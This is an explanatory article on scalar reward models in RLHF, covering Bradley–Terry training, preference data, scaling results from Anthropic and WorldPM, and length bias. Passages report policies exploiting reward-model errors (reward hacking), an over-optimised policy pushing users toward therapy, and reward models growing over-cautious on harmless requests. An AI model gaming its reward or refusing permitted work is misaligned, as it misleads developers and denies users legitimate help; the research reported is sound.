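# Scalar reward models in RLHF: how they scale and where they fail

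## How a scalar reward model is trained, tested and used

A scalar reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers make one by adapting a language model and training it on human comparisons between responses. They then train another language model, called the policy, to write responses that get a high number. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

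RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries of the same text they prefer. Early experiments used such comparisons to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Both teams trained an initial policy on examples written by people, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then optimised the policy against the reward model. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a scalar scorer trained on preference pairs is now also standard for models that handle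 images.

### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the person who wrote the post. Hired labellers then compared two summaries at a time and picked the better one. The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

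To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller four to nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The same responses recur across these pairs, and when the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, because the model scored each response once rather than once per pair.

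Some developers also ask annotators how strong their preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Developers still reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so slight and overwhelming preferences count the same. The label only ranks the two responses, so both may be wrong. Lambert adds that comparisons help most when the responses come from the model that the developers are about to train, or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways.

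Labels can come from verifiers as well as people. A verifier is a program or procedure that checks a response against a known answer, a test or a rule. Where one exists, developers can use it to pair a correct solution with an incorrect one automatically.

### Replacing the last layer

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) formally describes a language model as having two parts. The backbone converts the text so far into a list of D numbers, the hidden representation h. The last layer, the unembedding matrix, has one row of D numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Multiplying the matrix by h gives every possible next token a score, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities.

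To build a scalar reward model, developers take off the unembedding matrix and put a single row of D numbers, w, in its place. For a prompt x and a response y, the output is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The h in question usually belongs to the last token, by which point the backbone has processed the entire prompt and response. In a model with D = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the swap replaces about 410 million numbers with 4,096. Tools built for language models need reworking as a result. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, starts from the observation that existing tools index their results by token, whereas a reward has no token.

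The reward model keeps the language model's backbone, so it starts with whatever the language model had learned about text. Training normally adjusts the backbone along with w, though *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a version that freezes the backbone and trains only the final row. Either way, the model computes the score in one pass through the network and writes no intermediate text in which to work through a long calculation.

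### The Bradley–Terry model

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Almost everyone uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. They assumed that each item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number, gives

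P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

For each preference pair, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

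Suppose the model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer A. If the label is A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the label is B, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change.

| Score difference, A minus B | Implied preference for A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
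|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a confident success lowers it, so when people disagree about a pair, the gap between its two scores settles at a finite value. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair, 73 choose A and 27 choose B, and every judgment enters the training data. At a gap of 1.0, each vote for A pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, and each vote for B pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. The totals cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), so the gap settles at 1.0, which implies the 73% preference for A that people showed. However, developers often take a majority vote first. The pair then has only the label A, which keeps pushing the gap wider, even past 1.0.

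Because only differences between scores matter, the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Comparing scores across prompts is even less reliable. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss would not change if the model added 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and left the scores for another prompt unchanged. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) advise treating such scores mainly as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

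### Two uses of the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the response with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change, but every answer requires generating and scoring n responses.

Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy to write high-scoring responses at the first attempt. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete response, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many rounds, the policy can become very different from the one training started with.

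KL divergence measures that drift. Take a response y that the optimised policy π has written, and compare the probability that π gives it with the probability that the starting policy π₀ gives it. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the responses that π writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted this log ratio from the reward, so that the policy trained on

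R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β sets how much the drift costs. Small changes add up over a long answer. Suppose every token of a 200-token response has become 10% more likely than it was under the starting policy. The log ratio is then 200 × log 1.1, or about 19. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.95, and a response that scored 1.2 is left with 0.25.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training, where the scores are more likely to be right. Best-of-n also causes drift, even though the policy's weights stay fixed, because the selected responses are not a typical sample of what the policy writes.

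### Testing a reward model

The most common test is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs held out of training for which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so a pair counts the same whether the two scores differ by a little or a lot.

A harder version of the test uses more incorrect responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares one correct response with three incorrect ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it gives the correct response the highest score. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Accuracy on pairs of responses cannot be converted exactly into accuracy on this test. A model that wins 80% of its individual comparisons would win all three about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if the comparisons were independent. The true figure will usually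 be higher, because all three comparisons involve the same correct response.

Neither test involves a policy, though the purpose of a reward model is to train a better one. The direct check is to train a policy with the reward model and have people judge its output. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a small policy trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a policy ten times larger, trained only on examples, the figure was 43%.

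Such experiments are resource-intensive, so researchers would like to use accuracy as a substitute. Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 candidate answers on a range of tasks, and the quality of the choices correlated at 0.87 with the models' scores on their benchmark. Reinforcement learning results were less predictable. Among 17 reward models used for PPO training, benchmark scores identified the weak ones, but the decent and good ones produced similar policies. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among leading reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting policies. The spread of a reward model's scores may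 partly explain this. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that a policy can still learn slowly from an accurate reward model if the model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy currently writes.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

No reward model, however large, can reach 100% accuracy on human preference labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the assumption behind most preference training, which is that some share of the population prefers response A to response B and each label is a random draw from that population. If 73% prefer A, the best prediction is always A, which matches a randomly chosen person's label 73% of the time.

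A reward model's best possible accuracy can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree with one another. On that same pair, where 73% of people prefer one response, two people chosen at random agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), while the best prediction matches a single person 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. The best possible accuracy would also be 72.6% if that figure came from a mixture of unanimous and evenly split pairs, but about 84% if every pair were equally contested. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, which is somewhere between 3 and 14 points below the best possible accuracy. The agreement rate alone is not enough to narrow that range.

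More careful labelling would raise the ceiling only to a limited extent, because people often disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found real disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of it came from differences of taste, such as how long an answer should be, or from ambiguous prompts, and less came from outright errors in the responses. Tests with verifiably correct answers don't have this limit, which is one reason benchmark designers like them.

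### Three separate questions

Discussions of whether scalar reward models "work" often run together three questions that need different evidence.

One test of a reward model is how well it predicts which response people prefer, or which one is correct. Pairwise accuracy measures this directly, as the share of pairs in which the model gives that response the higher score. A model may fail only because it lacks data, knowledge or the ability to do a calculation.

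Another question is whether any single number per response, even a perfectly learned one, could reproduce the preferences. A single score forces a consistent order. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, and the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. Human judgments need not follow this pattern. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or one group may want brevity where another wants detail. Lambert describes preference modelling as compressing many dimensions into one, and the dispute is over how much this loses in practice.

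The last question is whether a scalar score gives the learner enough information. A policy that writes a two-page solution with one wrong step gets a single low score, with no sign of which step was wrong. *R1-Reward* (2025) objects that a scalar discards the explanations that good annotators can supply. This objection would apply even to a reward model that ranked every pair of solutions correctly.

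## Anthropic's preference models, 2021–2022: accuracy against size and data

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the accuracy of reward models for summaries improves with size and data. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic extended such measurements to a wider range of tasks and to larger reward models, which it called preference models. It built them from seven language models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All seven had the same basic design and were trained on 400 billion tokens of text, so differences between them came mainly from size.

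### Comparisons or imitation

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested when training on comparisons works better than imitation learning, a simpler method in which a model sees only good responses and learns to predict them token by token. A reward model also learns from the bad response in each pair.

The team tested both methods on nine datasets. Three were ranked, meaning that quality comes in degrees, as it does with summaries. The other six were binary, meaning that a response is either right or wrong. An imitation model gives no score, so the researchers counted it as correct on a pair if it assigned the better response a higher average log probability per token.

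On the ranked datasets, reward models were much more accurate than imitation models, and their lead tended to grow with model size. On the binary datasets, the two performed about equally well. One binary experiment used about 500,000 Python functions from public code repositories. Language models wrote new versions of each function, and automatic tests sorted these into correct and incorrect. The reward model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect versions, while the imitation model trained only on correct ones. Each then ranked 100 new attempts at functions it had not seen, and their top choices were correct about equally often.

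A likely reason is that when quality is graded, developers using imitation learning have to choose between the few best examples and a larger set that includes mediocre ones. With right-or-wrong answers, every correct example is worth copying.

The pattern may not hold everywhere, since another group had recently found that, on maths problems, a model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones gained more from extra data than one trained by imitation. Askell and colleagues suggested that imitation was unusually strong in their own experiment because their models had already trained on millions of Python files. The two kinds of task are also not sharply distinct, because code that passes its tests can still vary in quality.

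### Pre-training on forum votes

Human comparisons are expensive, so the team took free ones from public websites. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers, each pair to the same question. The team ranked answers by upvotes, with a bonus if the asker had accepted the answer. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments, also ranked by votes. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text counted as better.

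The reward models trained first on these pairs and then on a small target dataset. With only 500 target pairs, the first stage clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 target pairs, it still helped the large models, though less.

Surprisingly, pre-training worked better when the researchers discarded the ranking. If answer A had beaten answer B, they made two new pairs and trained the model to score A labelled "good" above A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" above B labelled "good". Compared with ranked pre-training, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points when the target dataset had 500 pairs, and by about 2 points when it had 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model has to unlearn the forum's ranking before it can learn a different one. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary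 order. The more they scrambled the order used in pre-training, the more slowly the model learned the original order, and with enough scrambling it did worse than with no pre-training.

The models also had to keep training on ordinary text prediction during this stage. Without it, models pre-trained on votes eventually performed worse than models that skipped that pre-training, perhaps because they learned to rely on superficial features such as length. Later work scaled the approach to 15 million forum votes.

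### How accuracy rises

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used comparisons that Anthropic collected itself. It hired crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with its models and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Those on the red-teaming task tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers dropped pairs in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference.

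| Source of the responses | Helpfulness pairs | Red-teaming pairs | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial 52-billion-parameter model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | None | 67% |

Most of the scaling experiments used the first two groups, about 140,000 pairs. Each reward model trained on each pair once, so its accuracy partway through training is roughly what it would have reached with a smaller dataset.

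Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of both model size and data. For the helpfulness pairs, Bai and colleagues fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of pairs. They did not state the base of the logarithm, but their other formulas use natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, the fit gives these accuracies:

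| Parameters | 10,000 pairs | 80,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| 810 million | 65.5% | 68.6% |
| 52 billion | 68.4% | 71.5% |

Doubling the data adds about one percentage point of accuracy, and so does quadrupling the number of parameters. A gain of three points would take about seven times the data or about 70 times the parameters. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because disagreement between people keeps the best possible accuracy below 100%.

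The fit has several exceptions. Trends were less regular when the researchers mixed helpfulness and red-teaming pairs. On OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, the learning curves changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The researchers wondered whether this was related to the 6-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries, but did not test this. In the earlier forum-vote experiments, the 52-billion-parameter model had also departed from the trend for unknown reasons.

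Larger models were also better at handling helpfulness and red-teaming pairs at once, a benefit the formula leaves out. A reward model trained only on helpfulness pairs did much worse than guessing on red-teaming pairs, and vice versa, because a flat refusal is usually harmless but rarely helpful. Giving the red-teaming pairs ten times as much weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

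More recent accuracy figures for general chat are not obviously higher, although they come from different data. In *DualEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, a proprietary reward model picked the response humans preferred in 74% of 376 general pairs, and a public one did so in 60%. On 120 maths pairs, the figures were 87.5% and 71%.

### Calibration, Elo and the best responses

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Multiplying every score by ten would turn a predicted preference of 73% into one of more than 99.99% without changing accuracy. Researchers therefore also test calibration, which is how closely predicted preference rates match observed ones. If a model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring response in about 73% of pairs with a score gap of about 1.0.

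The models trained on helpfulness pairs alone were very well calibrated. Those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, as people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the score gap implied. Askell and colleagues had found good calibration on summaries for all but the smallest model. Calibration varies more among newer models. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured it for the reward models tested on RewardBench 2. Accurate models tended to be well calibrated, but the link was weakest for maths and for instructions with exact constraints. The researchers suggested that a small error on such tasks can ruin the whole response, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

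Calibration also lets researchers convert scores into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player who leads by ΔE Elo points wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−ΔE/400)) of games. Setting this equal to the Bradley–Terry formula gives ΔE = (400 / ln 10) × Δr, or about 174 Elo points for each point of reward. A model with an average lead of 1.0 in reward should therefore win 73% of comparisons.

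The reward models were less accurate at comparing good responses. When Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell, and fell further as they raised the threshold. Some of this drop is inevitable, because two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. But good responses are also harder to tell apart, and the training data contained few of them. Accuracy also falls from 74% to 67% across the table of data sources, which fits this pattern.

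The remedy was to collect new comparisons from the latest policies, retrain the reward model and repeat. To check that the benefit did not come merely from having more data, the team trained two policies in the same way, each with a reward model trained on 44,000 pairs. One reward model's pairs all came from the initial model, while the other's were split evenly among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model used the mixed data.

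### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

A policy can raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the reward model, without writing better responses. Human comparisons would reveal this, but they are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper check. They split their preference pairs in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored the policy's responses with both. If the gains were real, the two scores should rise together.

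The two reward models' scores agreed at first. In the main run, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, and the model used to train the policy gave the higher score. Policies of every size eventually showed the same divergence. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models ended with poor scores from a 52-billion-parameter model, and larger test models distinguished strong policies from weak ones more clearly.

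The check can miss errors that both reward models share, which they may, because they came from the same language models and learned from the same pool of crowdworkers. Crowdworkers also compared versions of the final policy directly, and its Elo rating rose much less than the reward model had predicted. A significant part of the gap arose because the policy was trained to add one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers' conversations developed turn by turn with the models under test. Scoring the crowdworkers' actual conversations removed only that part of the gap.

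In these experiments, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy for much of training, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues explained this by considering a small change δ in the policy. The reward changes in proportion to δ because the starting policy was not already at a peak of the reward. KL divergence grows in proportion to δ² because it is zero at the starting point and cannot be negative. The gain in reward therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

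Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, with a KL divergence of about log n, or 2.8 for n = 16. Doubling the gain at n = 16 would require a KL divergence of 11.1, or n = 65,536.

Bai and colleagues guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit of this form for a simplified setting in which the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The average gain in true quality cannot exceed

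σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it slowly. If pM grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the limit goes up by 14%. In experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, a law of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Other researchers have fitted laws for the point beyond which further optimisation makes responses worse.

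One of Anthropic's early policies was over-optimized for harmlessness and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed the red-teaming data, in which workers had always picked the more harmful response, so the reward model was trained on many examples of what to avoid but few of thoughtful replies to difficult requests.

### Unreliable labels and confident errors

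Anthropic vetted its crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices. When the researchers labelled about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, although the two figures measure different things. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This is possible because training on many noisy labels can average out some of the noise.

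Averaging does not remove errors that most workers make. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have checked with a click. In the 2021 study, workers also rated the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models almost equally, although ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the workers' simple instructions and incentive to finish quickly. Bai and colleagues concluded that people giving feedback stop penalising errors that are subtle enough, and that developers may not want to rely on human feedback for honesty.

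Hiring experts changes the labels but doesn't settle which are right. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Both groups were internally unanimous on 2,885 pairs, but even on those, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all pairs.

The reward models nevertheless did well on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, made up of about 200 pairs of answers written by Anthropic's researchers. The best score was 86%, whereas people averaged 75% in a trial by another research team. The test is easier in one respect than predicting crowdworkers' choices, because the researchers wrote each pair intending one answer to be better.

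However, the reward model's three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a fluent answer with wrong numbers far above one that admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The fluent answer claims to have searched already, cites a government website, and puts the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250. The real figures are 538 and 270.

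Bai and colleagues noted that the misleading answer was probably out of distribution for the reward model, because people had written it, whereas all the training responses came from language models.

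## WorldPM: training on 15 million forum votes

In 2021 Anthropic first trained its reward models on forum votes so that they needed fewer human comparisons afterwards. That work left open whether reward models keep improving as the number of votes grows. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, set out to measure this in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs, then tested them on 12 sets of pairs from other sources.

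### From votes to preference pairs

The team scored each Stack Exchange answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes and adding one point if the asker had accepted it. Any two answers to the same question with different scores could form a preference pair. Most questions have only one answer, and many answers have no votes, which made much of the site unusable.

Reward models trained only on pairs with a vote gap of one or two points did about as well on most tests as models trained on pairs with a gap of at least 11. The exception was RewardBench, where the small-gap models scored 80% and the large-gap models scored 85%.

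To choose a forum, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. In the table, "chat preferences" are choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. "Right answers" is the average over five sets of questions whose answers a verifier can check.

| Training data | Chat preferences | Right answers | RewardBench |
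|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, maths section only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Stack Exchange data gave the best results on every test. Its maths section alone did almost as well as the whole site, even on general chat, so the topic of the questions seems to matter less than how carefully a community writes and votes.

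The researchers also tried filtering the data by dropping pairs where an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the votes. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% for models trained on Quora data, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. Models trained only on the discarded pairs agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 37% to 38% of the time, well below chance. Wang and colleagues concluded that the discarded votes express real preferences that point the other way, and they left the data unfiltered. But if those votes push a model away from what people choose elsewhere, many of them are misleading for this purpose, even if they are sincere. The better argument for keeping them is that removing them gained so little.

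Each model then trained on every pair once, in batches of 10,000, for about 1,500 updates. During the 72-billion-parameter run, the training loss declined gradually, then dropped suddenly at around 12.6 million pairs, just as the gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust the weights) briefly spiked. The researchers call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preference. However, this is one event in one run, and a change in the mix of pairs late in the data could also lower the loss. Only a second run with the pairs in a different order could rule that out.

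### Three patterns in test loss

The team tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on each test set during training. The results depended on the kind of judgment the test required.

Three test sets contained deliberately flawed responses, which were either good responses with factual errors inserted or polished ones that were incomplete or off topic. On all three, the loss fell along a power law at every model size, so each doubling of the training data cut it by roughly the same percentage.

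Six test sets had right answers, and covered code, maths, general knowledge, graduate-level science (GPQA) and instructions that a program can check. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not generalise to any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on simple programming problems and checkable instructions, but its loss rose on harder code and GPQA. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six. Wang and colleagues describe this as an emergent ability, but with only three sizes, the experiment cannot show whether the ability appears abruptly or gradually between 7 and 72 billion parameters. A rising loss also doesn't always mean falling accuracy, because confident mistakes raise the loss so much.

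The last three sets recorded subjective preferences: the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgments. On these sets, the loss soon stopped falling or rose for every model size. The smallest model was clearly worse than the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, which were about equal.

In safety tests, the models kept or improved their ability to recognise good responses to dangerous requests, but late in training their loss rose on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had become too cautious about topics such as weapons in video games.

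### Length and formatting

Reward models often score long answers higher regardless of quality. This is called length bias, and similar biases exist for bold text, lists and headings. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are systematically over-represented among the preferred responses in preference datasets, so a model that learns to favour length will often pick the preferred one. Longer answers also tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, perhaps because their writers put in more effort.

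Wang and colleagues measured how closely the models' choices followed length and formatting on held-out forum pairs. Voters somewhat preferred longer answers, but the models preferred them more strongly. This excess reliance on length shrank as the data and the models grew.

Splitting the held-out pairs by length showed how the correction happened. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, which were the majority, and only 57% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. A model that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%, so the model was already using more than length. As training continued, accuracy on the first group held steady, while accuracy on the second rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data.

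The change also affected which responses the models selected. When the reward models picked the best of 256 responses, their picks became shorter as training progressed, and the largest model picked shorter responses than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

### Why the subjective tests stayed flat

Wang and colleagues suggest that subjective tests often reward the very features that their models learn to discount. To check this, they separated style from content. For each pair they computed

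R = αD + β · Z

where D is the difference between the two reward scores and Z lists the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They then chose the weights α and β that best predicted the test labels. Any taste for long or heavily formatted answers goes into the second term, and so no longer counts against a reward model that lacks it.

The adjustment had a large effect on the results for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the effect grew with model size and training data. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind.

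Two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge gave similar evidence. On Arena Hard, the judge is told to value concise answers, and the quality of the selected responses kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, the judge is told only to pick the best output from a human perspective. Scores there closely followed response length, and the largest model's scores peaked after 600,000 pairs.

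This explains only part of the pattern. Even after the adjustment, more training data did not improve results on the subjective tests, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as an open question. Adjusting for style barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, so length and formatting do not explain why the loss stayed flat there.

Another possible explanation is that votes from one community only partly predict the preferences of another. In Anthropic's experiments, accuracy on chat comparisons rose steadily with data, but the training and test pairs came from the same crowdworkers. WorldPM's accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs also kept rising. Once a model has learned the preferences that Stack Exchange voters share with other people, further votes may mostly teach it preferences specific to Stack Exchange. On this view, subjective preference is learnable, but beyond a certain point more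 forum votes don't help a model learn it.

### Fine-tuning on human comparisons

The team then fine-tuned the forum-trained models on three ordinary preference datasets. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's style-adjusted pairwise accuracy without and with forum training.

| Fine-tuning data | Chat preferences | Competition maths | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 57.7% → 59.6% |
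| 100,000 pairs | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 59.2% → 61.2% |
| 800,000 pairs | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% | 62.5% → 63.8% |

The forum stage helped most where human data was scarce, which matches Anthropic's 2021 finding. It improved results far more in maths than in chat or science. On graduate-level science questions, where guessing is right half the time, the best model was right less than two-thirds of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter models were right 55% to 58% of the time.

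Fine-tuning also lowered the largest model's accuracy on a test with planted factual errors, from about 90% to between 79% and 85%, depending on the dataset. Training on ordinary human comparisons seems to have undone part of what the model had learned from the forum.

Finally, the team compared two reward models by using each for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter policy. Both were trained on the same in-house preference data, but only one had first been trained on the forum votes. The policy trained with that one scored higher on all five in-house benchmarks, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code. These benchmarks follow the Arena Hard method, so the gains reflect an AI judge's opinions.

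Wang and colleagues note that rules and tests can now check most maths and code, and that reward models are still needed mainly for subjective qualities. But forum data improved the reward models most reliably on tasks with right answers and least reliably on subjective ones. They conclude that progress on subjective tasks will depend more on better annotation than on more pre-training data.

### Do reward models fail because they have too little data?

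Because the loss on planted flaws fell at every size, Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models' known vulnerabilities may come from insufficient training data. But in their forum comparison, 800,000 Reddit pairs produced a much worse model than 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, which suggests that the amount of data is not the only factor.

Later measurements of length bias complicate it further. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. The models agreed with the human choice between 20% and 51% of the time. One of the worst, at 23%, was a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) family, whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs. The best had trained on about 2.4 million pairs, but it was also larger,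 with 7 billion parameters.

Liu, Miao and colleagues then improved these models without retraining them. They left the backbone's representation h alone and changed only the final row w. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they found the direction C in which h tends to move when the attribute changes, and reduced w along it:

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

where λ sets the strength of the correction. They chose λ so that accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by no more than a fixed amount. Combining several such corrections raised average accuracy on the style-conflict pairs from 33% to 51%. Since the backbone did not change, it must already have held information that the final row was weighing badly, and in that respect more data was not what the models lacked. Still, 51% is only about as good as guessing.

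Removing length bias from the training data can leave a reward model biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on grade-school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a wordy correct answer (477 words). An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove this preference, favoured concise answers and were more likely to choose the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy.

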